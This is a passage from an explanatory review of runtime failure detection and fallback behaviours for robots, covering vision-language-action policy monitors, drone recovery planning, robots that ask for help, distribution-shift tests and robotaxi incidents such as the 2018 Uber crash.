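| Stop if the risk is at least 50% after exactly 60 actions | 459 | 94 |
| Stop the first time the risk reaches 50%, up to action 60 | 542 | 381 |

Checking once, after 60 actions, prevents nearly five failures for each success it loses, while refusing flagged starts prevents about one. The last rule loses four times as many successes as a single check because the risk often rises briefly during attempts that go well.

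The results in all three rows were calculated after the attempts had finished, and nobody stopped the arm during any of them. In a kitchen, the mug might already be on the floor by the sixtieth action.

Two of the errors show why the remaining cases are hard. In one attempt under changed light, the arm paused while grasping an object, which left the estimated risk at 52%, but the arm then completed the task. Another attempt, against a changed background, looked uneventful after 60 actions, and the estimated risk was 42%. The arm then barely moved for about a hundred actions and ran out of time.

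### Learning from successes only

VLA-Scope needs examples of failure, which can be hard to collect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that failed in at least five ways when placing a square on a peg. It dropped the square early or late, never picked it up, or left it tilted in one direction or another. Their system, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful rollouts and treats departures from them as signs of failure.

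Its best score, logpZO, uses a flow, a network that gradually transforms an observation into a list of numbers $Z$. Training adjusts the flow so that observations from successful rollouts come out as ordinary Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the list:

$$s = \lVert Z \rVert^2$$

If $Z$ has 512 numbers, observations like those in training score about 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so a score of 700 would stand out.

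The flow could also give the density of the observation itself, but that requires estimating how much the flow stretches or squeezes volume, which is difficult in many dimensions. LogpZO leaves out this volume term, but its score still depends on which flow the network learns, since Le Lan and Dinh showed that a different map to the same Gaussian can swap the scores of an ordinary point and an outlier.

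Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary over the episode. They collect successful rollouts of the policy, average their scores at each moment and add a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that, with a chosen probability, the scores of a new successful rollout of the same kind should stay below the threshold throughout. If the gripper normally blocks the camera while closing on a mug, the threshold can be higher at that moment.

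FAIL-Detect reportedly found failures more accurately and sooner than earlier monitors, both in simulation and on physical robots. The physical tests included unfamiliar scenes in which the robot could still succeed. A robot trained with white and grey towels could clean up a spill with a green one. Another could fold a towel that started out crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, although it usually failed.

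Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, take a novelty score from inside the policy instead of training a separate network. Many VLA models plan a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk, and have a separate embedding for each action in it. The researchers fit a Gaussian to the embeddings at each position in the chunk, using the data on which they had fine-tuned the policy. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance at any position:

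$$s_t = \max_j\,(z_{t,j}-\mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1}(z_{t,j}-\mu_j)$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is the embedding at time $t$ for the $j$-th planned action. These policies start each plan from random noise, so the same image would normally produce a different embedding every time. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by drawing one noise sample and reusing it whenever they compute the score.

Preparing the score took about an hour for one task and required no examples of failure. Computing logpZO from the same embeddings needed extra training and did no better on average. The threshold stays constant through the episode because some tasks, such as one with a drawer, vary too much in length for a threshold that changes on a fixed schedule.

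### Learning from failures

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) object to treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure, because builders want VLA models to attempt new tasks. The paper cites success rates of 30% to 60% on tasks the model has had no extra training for.

They examined the internal features of one such policy, π0-FAST, during ten long simulated tasks. When they projected the features onto a plane, those from failing rollouts gathered in the same region, even though the tasks involved different objects and instructions. One rollout's features entered this "failure zone" only after the robot dropped a pot.

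SAFE trains a small network to recognise such features. It needs successful and failed rollouts, but only one label for each whole rollout. In the simpler version, the network $g$ converts the features $e_\tau$ at each moment into a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each contribution between 0 and 1. If the contributions average 0.1 in a successful rollout and 0.6 in a failed one, their totals after 50 moments are 5 and 30. The threshold varies over time and comes from successful rollouts, as in FAIL-Detect.

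Labelling a whole failed rollout as failure includes its ordinary first seconds and the moments after a mug has broken. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that those later moments train a monitor to recognise failures that have already happened. They used Gemini to find the point in each video where the mistake became apparent or a person would have taken over, and trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, only on the moments up to that point. The labels cost about one cent per failed episode.

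The researchers count an alarm as timely only if it comes at or before the failure. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of episodes would score 20%. In simulation, when they left an entire skill, such as pushing buttons, out of the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% on that skill and the better version of SAFE scored 30.1%.

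VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, which could help a robot choose between stopping and trying again. For unseen skills, its top three predictions included the right kind 56% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

### Changes of plan

A robot's planned actions can give a warning without access to the policy's internal features. Suppose a policy plans ten actions, the robot carries out four, and the policy plans another ten. The last six actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first six of the new one. If the old plan moves the gripper left at one of those moments and the new plan moves it right, the policy has changed its planned motion.

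Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure this change as the average squared difference between the overlapping parts:

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-k)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-k-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i\,|\,t-k} - a_{t+i\,|\,t}\right\rVert^2$$

The policy plans $H$ actions of $D$ numbers each, and the robot carries out $k$ of them before the policy plans again. $a_{t+i\,|\,t-k}$ is the old plan's action for time $t+i$. A second signal measures the overall size of the planned actions, because oversized corrections often precede a failure.

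A small network combines the two signals with the time and a description of the task. It trains on 50 rollouts per task, both successes and failures. The alarm sounds once the failure probability exceeds a constant threshold. The default threshold should keep false alarms to 15% of successful rollouts.

Huang and colleagues tested early warning using only the first quarter of each simulated rollout. On tasks absent from training, ROC-AUC averaged 0.738 for ActProbe and 0.648 for SAFE's simpler version. On tasks included in training, ActProbe averaged 0.773 and the simpler SAFE averaged 0.762.

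VLA-FAIL monitors changes of plan as well as novelty. Seligmann and colleagues divide the disagreement between plans by the arm's speed, since a one-centimetre error matters more when the arm is lowering a mug than when it is crossing the table. They also smooth the result by giving each new value a weight of only 10%, so the smoothed signal takes seven plans to reflect more than half of a sudden, lasting rise. The system raises an alarm when either the disagreement or the Mahalanobis distance exceeds its threshold.

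A single change of plan may mean little when a task has several good solutions. For example, a robot arm can go around a bowl on the left or the right, and a policy that draws its plans at random may switch between the two. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which therefore draws many plans at each step and compares the sets across steps. If half of the plans go left each time, the mix has not changed.

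But once the arm has committed to going left, the plans that go right disappear from the collection, although the arm is still following its original plan. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that such cases cause false alarms in Sentinel's comparison. They also found that drawing 32 plans made the method too slow to run alongside the policies they tested.

Sentinel uses a constant threshold for changes of plan and needs no failed rollouts. It also has a second detector for failures in which the arm moves smoothly, such as when it puts a mug on the wrong shelf. For these, a vision-language model judges from camera images whether the robot is making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the two detectors as complementary.

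A judge of this kind could catch a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, which Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge VLA-FAIL may miss. But a lack of progress takes time to show, and Gu and colleagues warn that consulting a large vision-language model slows a robot considerably.

How well a change of plan warns of failure also depends on the policy. In Seligmann and colleagues' simulated tests, Sentinel's comparison of plans averaged 1.00 for area under the precision-recall curve with the policy X-VLA, but 0.45 with π0.5. The two policies fail at different rates, which affects this measure, but other monitors showed a much smaller gap between them.

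### Harmless changes and unfamiliar failures

A monitor trained only on successes can react to a kind of failure nobody has recorded, if the failure makes the robot's observations or plans unusual. If hot wax spills from an unfamiliar candle holder onto the table, the camera image will probably differ from anything in the training data. But the holder looked just as unfamiliar while it stood safely, so the monitor may have raised an alarm before anything went wrong.

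A monitor trained on failures can learn that a green towel is harmless, but only if its data include successes with unfamiliar towels. It may also have no reason to raise an alarm over wax if all its recorded failures involve dropped mugs. The tests give some idea of how well such monitors cope with new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues' timely-detection scores fell sharply when they moved from skills in the training data to a skill left out of it:

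| Monitor | Skills in training | Skill left out |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| SAFE, better version | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| Difference in Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| Random alarms at the start | 20% | 20% |

The distance score did best on familiar skills and worse than random alarms on new ones. It subtracts the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes, so it doesn't measure novelty alone. A new skill may lie far from both, and the difference is then a poor indicator of risk.

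Gu and colleagues found smaller drops in performance in their simulated tests. The ROC-AUC of the simpler version of SAFE fell from 0.814 on familiar tasks to 0.780 on new ones, while that of their adaptation of logpZO fell from 0.797 to 0.710. This supports their view that signs of failure carry over between tasks better than signs of familiarity do. But ROC-AUC does not measure whether the alarm came before the failure, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

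Neither test isolates unfamiliar kinds of failure. A robot that learns to stack bowls may still fail by dropping one, just as it dropped objects in other tasks. The results may therefore overstate how well monitors detect failures unlike any in the training data.

The ranking of the monitors also differs between studies. ActProbe outperforms SAFE on new tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but scores only 13.6% on the left-out skills in Podolinsky and colleagues' test, less than half of SAFE's score. Zhu and colleagues found the two almost level after 60 actions, at 0.813 and 0.806, both behind VLA-Scope. The tests use different policies, tasks and definitions of "early", and each group's own monitor has the best overall result in its test. These results do not show that one type of signal is generally better.

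### Calibrated alarms on new tasks

Most of these monitors use thresholds calibrated on successful rollouts from familiar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues tested whether the promised false-alarm rate holds on new tasks. They compared two conformal methods with Learn-then-Test, a procedure that checks many candidate thresholds and keeps only those that pass a statistical test.

A threshold passes if the calibration data show, with 90% confidence for the procedure as a whole, that false alarms stay below one limit and timely detections stay above another. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, whereas conformal prediction always returns a threshold if there are enough successes.

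Learn-then-Test is much stricter than a constant conformal threshold. Suppose the builders have 80 successful rollouts and want at most 15% false alarms. With a constant conformal threshold, 11 of the 80 would exceed it. With the settings that Podolinsky and colleagues used, Learn-then-Test would accept a threshold only if at most three rollouts exceeded it.

The researchers ran 14 simulated trials, changing which tasks were familiar and which were new. The table shows results on the new tasks. "Constant" and "varying" describe whether the conformal threshold changes during an episode.

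| False-alarm limit | Method | Trials with a threshold | Trials in which the limit held | Average false alarms | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Constant | 14 | 50% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 15% | Constant | 14 | 14% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| 15% | Varying | 14 | 29% | 21.9% | 32.8% |
| 15% | Learn-then-Test | 7 | 86% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | Learn-then-Test | 7 | 71% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
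| 30% | Constant | 14 | 0% | 56.9% | 77.3% |
| 30% | Learn-then-Test | 7 | 86% | 24.5% | 50.6% |

In their summary, Podolinsky and colleagues say their bounds held in up to 86% of runs on unseen tasks, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of the seven trials in which Learn-then-Test returned a threshold, and it refers only to the limit on false alarms. The 21% fits the constant threshold at limits of 15% or more, but the constant threshold stayed within a 10% limit in half of the trials, and the varying threshold stayed within a 15% limit in 29% of them.

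Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage comes from starting with a stricter threshold. With the false alarm limit set at 15%, it produced 5.3% false alarms on familiar tasks and 9.8% on new ones, while the constant threshold produced 14.2% and 25.8%. Both rates rose by a factor of about 1.8, but Learn-then-Test started low enough to stay under the limit.

The stricter threshold provides this margin but caught 27% of the failures in time instead of 51%. A builder could get a similar effect by setting a lower false-alarm rate in the conformal method. The constant threshold with a limit of 10% and Learn-then-Test with a limit of 20% both produced about 15.5% false alarms on new tasks, and they caught 35% and 37% of the failures in time, respectively.

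On familiar tasks, the constant threshold exceeded its limit in about four in ten trials, which Podolinsky and colleagues regard as a false sense of safety. But the conformal limit applies only to the average over many calibration sets, and that average was 14.2%, below the 15% limit. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, which covers the particular threshold in use, and this guarantee held in every trial on familiar tasks. In half of the trials, the method also flagged that the monitor could not meet the builders' requirements.

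Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks. The percentages show a direction more reliably than a rate, because there were at most ten certified trials at any limit and some trials shared the same new tasks.

Podolinsky and colleagues also derive a minimum for the share of alarms that are correct. With false alarms at 20% or less and timely detections at 35% or more, at least 71% of alarms are correct if the robot fails in 58% of episodes, roughly the rate in their data. For a robot that fails in only 5% of episodes, the same limits would guarantee just 8%. A more reliable robot therefore needs a monitor that meets much stricter limits if people are to take its alarms seriously.

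### Evidence from physical robots

Seligmann and colleagues ran the most extensive physical tests of these monitors. They used six tasks, including stacking blocks and handling cups, with about 80 rollouts for each policy. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for some of the tasks.

| Task and policy | Novelty alone | Change of plan alone | VLA-FAIL, using both |
|---|---|---|---|
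| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

Over all twelve pairs of task and policy, changes of plan alone averaged 0.89, and changes of plan combined with the novelty score averaged 0.86. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that only the combination is reliable across tasks. Adding the novelty score helped in the drawer task, but it seems to have added many false alarms in the kitchen task.

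Novelty tended to give the earlier warning, since it can be detected before the arm behaves erratically. It also did well when the policy kept repeating the same failed movement, because successive plans agreed with each other. The combined monitor added only 1% to 2% to each policy's planning time.

VLA-TuG performed worse outside simulation. Podolinsky and colleagues tested it on a Kinova arm with eight tasks and 399 rollouts, of which 254 failed. On tasks left out of training, it scored 25.8% for timely detection and the better version of SAFE scored 25.1%, not far above the 20% for random alarms. When the researchers moved the labelled failure times one second later, SAFE scored higher than VLA-TuG. Each trial had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, which is too few for Learn-then-Test and even for conformal prediction, which needs at least 19 to set a threshold for 5% false alarms.

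Huang and colleagues moved ActProbe from a simulated arm to a physical humanoid robot without further training. In 24 attempts to pick up a pear or a milk carton, it was right 11 times, meaning that it raised an alarm when the robot failed or raised none when the robot succeeded. SAFE was right five times, and a simplified version of Sentinel's comparison was right once. Either always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever matched more of the outcomes, would have been right at least 12 times.

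In nearly all of these tests, the alarm had no effect on the robot. Podolinsky and colleagues did demonstrate a response on the physical arm. When VLA-TuG raised an alarm as the gripper was about to miss a mushroom, the system paused the policy, moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom and let the policy continue. The gripper then picked up the mushroom. They did not measure how often such a correction works.

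## Physical robots with a fallback

An alarm can only protect a robot that has a second behaviour to switch to, and researchers have tried several on physical machines.

### Driving slowly in unfamiliar places

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, gave a camera-guided robot two ways of driving. It could drive fast using a neural network that had learned to predict collisions, or drive slowly and cautiously without relying on what the network had learned. An autoencoder's novelty score determined which it used.

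An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It is trained on the training images, so it usually rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version of an image $x$, the novelty score can be the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$.

In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than it did with the cautious behaviour alone. A corridor that takes 30 seconds at the cautious speed would then take 20. If the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the corridor as unfamiliar, the robot would need 23 seconds. Even if the detector flagged all of it, the robot would take 30 seconds, no longer than with the cautious behaviour alone, so the builders can set a strict threshold.

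Richter and Roy conclude that such a system can work in any environment, "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". This goes too far, because an autoencoder may reconstruct a plain wall almost perfectly even if it has never seen one, much as the generative models described earlier gave high likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. The cautious behaviour also has to be safe in the new place, and driving slowly doesn't help much if the robot's sensors can't detect a glass door.

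Driving slowly also let the robot collect images of the new place safely. After more training, it could drive fast there too.

Later systems applied similar ideas to the ground ahead of the robot. *GONet* (2018) describes a network that judges from camera images whether a robot can drive forward, and demonstrates it as an automatic emergency stop that prevents collisions and falls down stairs. Extended versions were more accurate when strong shadows changed how the surroundings looked. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) applied the approach outdoors and used the robot's own driving experience as training data, which makes the novelty of a scene a better guide to whether the robot can handle it.

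### Keeping an escape route open

A drone can't always stop and think. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP for robots that have to keep moving while they decide. It works as follows:

1. An object detector describes the camera image in words, such as "a drill on the ground". A small language model converts the description into an embedding.
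2. The system compares the embedding with those stored from earlier, uneventful flights. If nothing similar enough is stored, it raises an alarm.
3. A large language model then reads the description and decides whether the drone should continue or go to one of several recovery areas.
4. Until the answer arrives, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach all the recovery areas on offer.

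The novelty score in step 2 is the negative of the highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding $e_i$:

$$n(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

An exact match scores −1. In tests on written scene descriptions, the researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for familiar scenes, a standard practice for which they cite Richter and Roy. For the physical drone, they placed unfamiliar objects in the scene and chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the resulting anomalies. That threshold depends on how well the chosen objects represent what the drone will meet later.

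Step 4 matters because a drone keeps moving while it waits for an answer. At 2.5 metres per second, it travels 3.75 metres during a 1.5-second wait. A car park it could have reached when the alarm went off may be too far away by the time it gets the answer.

AESOP's planner therefore computes one plan for the normal task and one for each recovery area. The recovery plans must be identical for the longest time the answer might take, after which they can separate. The normal plan must share its first action with them, so the drone never takes a step that leaves it without a way to recover. The drone usually slows down after an alarm because that keeps more places within reach.

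Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the area the language model chooses. The proof assumes that the language model answers in time, that the planner predicts the drone's motion correctly and that the drone can stay safely in each area. It doesn't show that the language model chooses well.

With a planner that allowed for the delay, the drone reached the chosen area in all 500 simulated scenarios. It succeeded in 23% with a planner that kept a recovery plan but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that searched for a recovery plan only after detecting danger. The detector and the language model were therefore of little use without the first planner.

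The physical test used a small quadrotor, limited to one metre per second, in a room with motion-capture cameras. Its task was to land on a red box among objects such as a bicycle tyre and a football. The researchers staged four scenes:

| Scene | What the drone did |
|---|---|
| The red box is free | Landed on the red box |
| Another drone is on the red box | Turned back and landed on a blue box |
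| Drones are on both boxes | Went to a holding zone to hover |
| An unfamiliar keyboard is on the floor | Slowed down, then landed on the red box |

The stored flights already included drones on the ground, so only their position on the box was new. The keyboard was unfamiliar but didn't matter, and the drone lost a few seconds instead of abandoning its task. Sinha and colleagues report no success rates, so these flights show that the parts work together but not how often they fail.

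In one of the fallbacks, the drone made a small jump before landing on the blue box. The planner did not account for the air cushion that forms under a drone near a surface, and the motion-capture system had a blind spot above the box.

The system queried its language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, over the internet. In 500 trial queries, the model took 3.1 seconds on average to answer, and the researchers planned for a wait of 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile. About one answer in twenty should therefore come too late, although none did during the flights. The paper does not specify what the drone should do if an answer is late.

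In a written test with air taxi scenes, the same model intervened for 82% of the dangerous anomalies and 28% of the harmless ones. GPT-4 was better, at 89% and 10%, but took almost 19 seconds per answer on the drone's hardware. The drone planned only ten seconds ahead, so it couldn't have waited that long. Newer models may ease this trade-off between accuracy and speed.

Background shift was a more serious problem for the detector. In simulated driving, a version using CLIP image embeddings flagged 5% of ordinary scenes when its stored images covered the same routes. When the researchers removed those routes from the stored images, it flagged 57%, a false-alarm rate that would leave a drone waiting for answers during much of its flight.

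Describing the scene in words helped but did not solve the problem. A table in the appendix shows this version's false alarms rising from 5% to 19% on new routes, although the main text describes it as unaffected by changes in appearance. These figures also depend on correct lists of the objects in view. With the lists the object detector produced, accuracy was at most 70%, partly because the simulator's images looked unlike the detector's training photographs.

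### Asking which action is right

A robot arm at a table can usually wait, so it can ask someone for help. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robots That Ask For Help* with KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans the robot's actions. For example, a person might ask the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns each option a probability, $f(y)$. KnowNo keeps every option with

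$$f(y) \ge 1 - \hat{q}$$

and the robot acts only if exactly one option remains. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.45 and the metal bowl 0.40, the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85, it goes ahead.

Conformal prediction sets $\hat{q}$ from examples with known right actions. The researchers used 400 examples and adjusted the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for that particular set, as well as on average over many sets. To guarantee 85% correct plans with that confidence, they have to aim for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, the score is the lowest probability the model gives to a right action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

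Ren and colleagues ran 50 trials of KnowNo on an arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes. They also tested it on a wheeled robot in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds up the probabilities of the most likely options until the total reaches a set level. They tuned that rule to plan as well as KnowNo in simulation.

| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a question |
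|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting arm, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting arm, no questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen robot, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen robot, no questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, 75% and 85%. With 50 trials, a 74% task completion rate is consistent with a true rate between about 60% and 84%, so the arm's results can't confirm the guarantee very precisely.

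Asking clearly helped, but it took many questions. Each additional completed task required about 2.6 trials with questions on the sorting arm and 2.7 on the kitchen robot. By Chow's comparison, asking is worthwhile if the burden of answering one trial's questions is less than about 37% of the harm from a failure. That may hold when the failure is a metal bowl in a microwave, but not when it is a doughnut in the wrong box.

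The 92% partly reflects the design of the test, because the researchers gave the language model only some of the person's preferences. A robot that knows a household's habits might ask less often. Questions would be more frequent with a weaker language model. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the robot still met the target in the kitchen scenarios, but it needed the person's help in 86% of them, up from 67%.

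The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, although 87% of its plans were correct. A person can tell the robot which bowl to take, but the arm may still drop it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the arm carries out every action successfully, the person answers correctly, and the language model receives an accurate list of the objects.

Novel objects can violate the last assumption. If the vision system labels a candle holder as a mug, the language model receives the label "mug" and may choose a single action with high confidence, so the robot doesn't ask for help. KnowNo handles unclear instructions about correctly recognised objects, and detecting the mislabelled candle holder would require adding a novelty detector.

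KnowNo's guarantee, like any conformal one, also depends on new scenarios resembling the 400 examples. Ren and colleagues imagine the robot collecting its examples in the user's home, which would reduce the shift. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, which is a lot to ask of a new owner.

Unlike a robot that stops, a robot that asks learns the right answer and could use it to adjust the cut-off when conditions change. It would still learn little from cases where it was wrongly confident and didn't ask, unless the person complained.

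### Judging a change by its results

None of these signals directly measures whether the robot has become worse at its task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2025) uses the results of the robot's own attempts instead. It defines new conditions as out-of-distribution only if the robot performs worse on average than it did in training, so a new lamp that doesn't affect performance should not raise an alarm.

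For a grasp, the cost is 0 if the arm lifts the object properly and 1 if it doesn't. During training, the researchers compute an upper limit on the average cost to expect under training conditions. If $C_S$ is the average cost in $m$ training environments, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected cost is no more than

$$\bar{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{(\delta/2)^3}}{2m}}$$

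The researchers start with a broad distribution of possible policies and narrow it during training. $D$ measures how far the distribution has moved. The further it moves, the more the policy can fit chance features of the training set, so the limit has to be looser. More training environments make the limit tighter.

Farid and colleagues trained a grasping policy on 500 simulated mugs with $\delta = 0.01$ and report a limit of 0.1. The formula gives at least 0.14 for 500 mugs, so they presumably rounded the reported limit.

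The robot then makes $n$ attempts in the new conditions, with an average cost of $C'$. If the conditions are no harder than in training, the chance of an average that high is at most

$$e^{-2n(C' - \bar{C})^2}$$

whenever $C'$ is above the limit. If this number is 5% or less, the test declares a harmful shift. With a limit of 0.14, two failed grasps in a row give 5.2%, which is just too high, and three give 1.2%. A physical Franka arm that had trained only on mugs produced an alarm after three bowls.

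The same arm also tried to pick up mugs in sets of ten, which the researchers placed anywhere within a range that grew from 10 to 50 centimetres. The alarm went off only at 50 centimetres. All the mugs belonged to a familiar class, but the arm dropped or missed more of them as the range grew, so this background shift warranted an alarm.

In another experiment, a small drone made ten flights past obstacles in each setting. Its policy had been trained in simulation, but neither the move to the real world nor easier obstacle courses triggered an alarm. A fan at full strength, blowing at up to about five metres per second, did trigger one. The policy received only depth images, which don't show wind, so a novelty score computed from those images would have missed it.

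The test was less sensitive to narrower gaps between the obstacles. Courses with narrower gaps were meant to be harder, but ten flights didn't provide enough evidence for an alarm. A second version of the test has three possible results, "out-of-distribution", "within distribution" and "unknown", and limits the error rate of each of the first two.

In simulation, Farid and colleagues compared their method with two familiar novelty scores, the highest softmax probability and the largest logit. They rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the drone's average cost. The softmax score flagged all the test sets and the logit score flagged 98.6%, while their method flagged 0.1%.

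With this method, the robot has to fail before anyone learns that something is wrong. Moderate declines also take a long time to detect. If the arm's failure rate rose to 24%, ten points above the limit, the method would need about 150 attempts to raise an alarm. One candle holder a week would hardly change the average. The method can help decide whether a robot should keep working in a particular home, but not whether it should pick up the object in front of it.

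The 5% limit also applies to a single test on a batch whose size is set in advance, not to a test repeated after every grasp. The researchers would like to extend the method to attempts that arrive one at a time and to predicted costs, which would let the robot avoid some of the failures. They suggest that a drone could respond to an alarm by flying very cautiously or not at all, but they didn't test any response.

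### Borrowing a familiar response

The social robot ARI handles novelty quite differently. In *Cognitive Agentic AI* (2025), Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues had it watch people and comment on what they were doing. Its 14 known activities included drinking and sitting down, and it had ten sentences for each, such as "How does that taste?" for drinking.

One language model describes the camera image, and another reduces the description to keywords. The system compares these with the words it has stored for each activity. For activity $T_i$ and observed words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the similarity is proportional to

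$$J(T_i, W)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid T_i)$$

The probability $P(w_j \mid T_i)$ is the word's share of all the words stored for the activity. $J$ is the number of observed words that also occur in the activity's list, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. At a similarity of 90% or more, the robot treats the activity as familiar. Between 60% and 89%, it treats the activity as new but uses the sentences of the closest known activity. The researchers leave similarities below 60% to future work.

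The robot chose the sentences for cleaning when someone used a tissue, and those for sitting down when someone lay down. The second response may be harmless in a laboratory, but a person lying on the floor at home may have fallen, and a remark about sitting down would be the wrong reaction. The activities the robot most needs to recognise as new may resemble familiar ones.

The stored words also describe the background. In the paper's example for drinking, "stairs" occurs 1,200 times and "cup" 600 times among 7,200 words, so stairs count as stronger evidence of drinking than a cup does. Drinking might therefore look less familiar in a home without stairs.

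Ghamati and colleagues report 89% accuracy for detecting novel activities, measured on recorded videos and in a simulation, and 80% for adapting to them. The 80% comes from a single 30-minute session with the robot, and the paper doesn't give the number of activities or a false-alarm rate. The session shows that the system can run on a robot, but the 80% is a very uncertain estimate.

### When each fallback is safe, and who pays for it

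| Response | When it is safe | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | The slow behaviour can detect the new obstacles | Whoever is waiting for the robot |
| Keeping recovery areas within reach | An area is free, and the answer comes in time | The customer, whose parcel arrives late or in the wrong place |
| Asking which action is right | The robot can wait, and the person knows the answer | The person who answers |
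| Stopping after repeated failures | The failures do little harm | The owner of whatever the robot dropped |
| Borrowing a familiar response | A wrong response does no harm | The person who receives it |

Whoever sets the threshold may not bear the consequences. A manufacturer that wants few accidents can make its robots ask for help more often, which doesn't hurt the manufacturer until customers get tired of answering. A delivery company has the opposite incentive if it has to pay for every late parcel but not for frightening someone under its drone.

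The experiments had conditions that a home would lack. The researchers chose the disturbances and prepared fallbacks for them, and motion-capture cameras tracked both drones. In the sorting task, the researchers specified the person's preferences in advance and assumed faithful answers, so the robot never had to deal with someone who was out of the room or answered wrongly.

In the earlier calculation for the kitchen, a novelty detector made the robot safer only if the fallback failed less than 5.4% of the time. To show a failure rate that low with 95% confidence, builders would need 54 uses of the fallback without a failure. The sorting arm came closest to 54 uses, asking questions in 46 of its 50 trials, but it failed to complete 13 of the 50.

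## Robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis have to decide whether to continue, slow down, ask for help or stop in traffic that researchers don't control. Most of the recent evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which says it provides over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The public learns what robotaxis did from crash reports, recall filings, journalists and the companies themselves. Operators do not publish their novelty detectors, so outsiders can't tell whether a car gave a flooded road a high novelty score, or whether it computed a score at all.

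The records also don't include the number of situations that the cars handled well. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 cases of Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026. At half a million trips a week, that is about one case for every 260,000 trips. But only some of those trips used a freeway, and Waymo has not said how many closed lanes its cars avoided. The error rate would be 11% if the cars encountered 100 closed lanes and about 0.01% if they encountered 100,000.

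### A label that kept changing

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other".

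This system therefore had a "none of these" label, but the label didn't make the car drive more cautiously. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before emergency action because they were worried about false alarms, and this used up most of the time left for braking. A car at 40 miles per hour travels about 18 metres in one second. The delay had the same purpose as requiring three alarms in a row.

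The operator behind the wheel was the fallback, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her and that Uber had not adequately supervised its operators.

### Water that the car had detected

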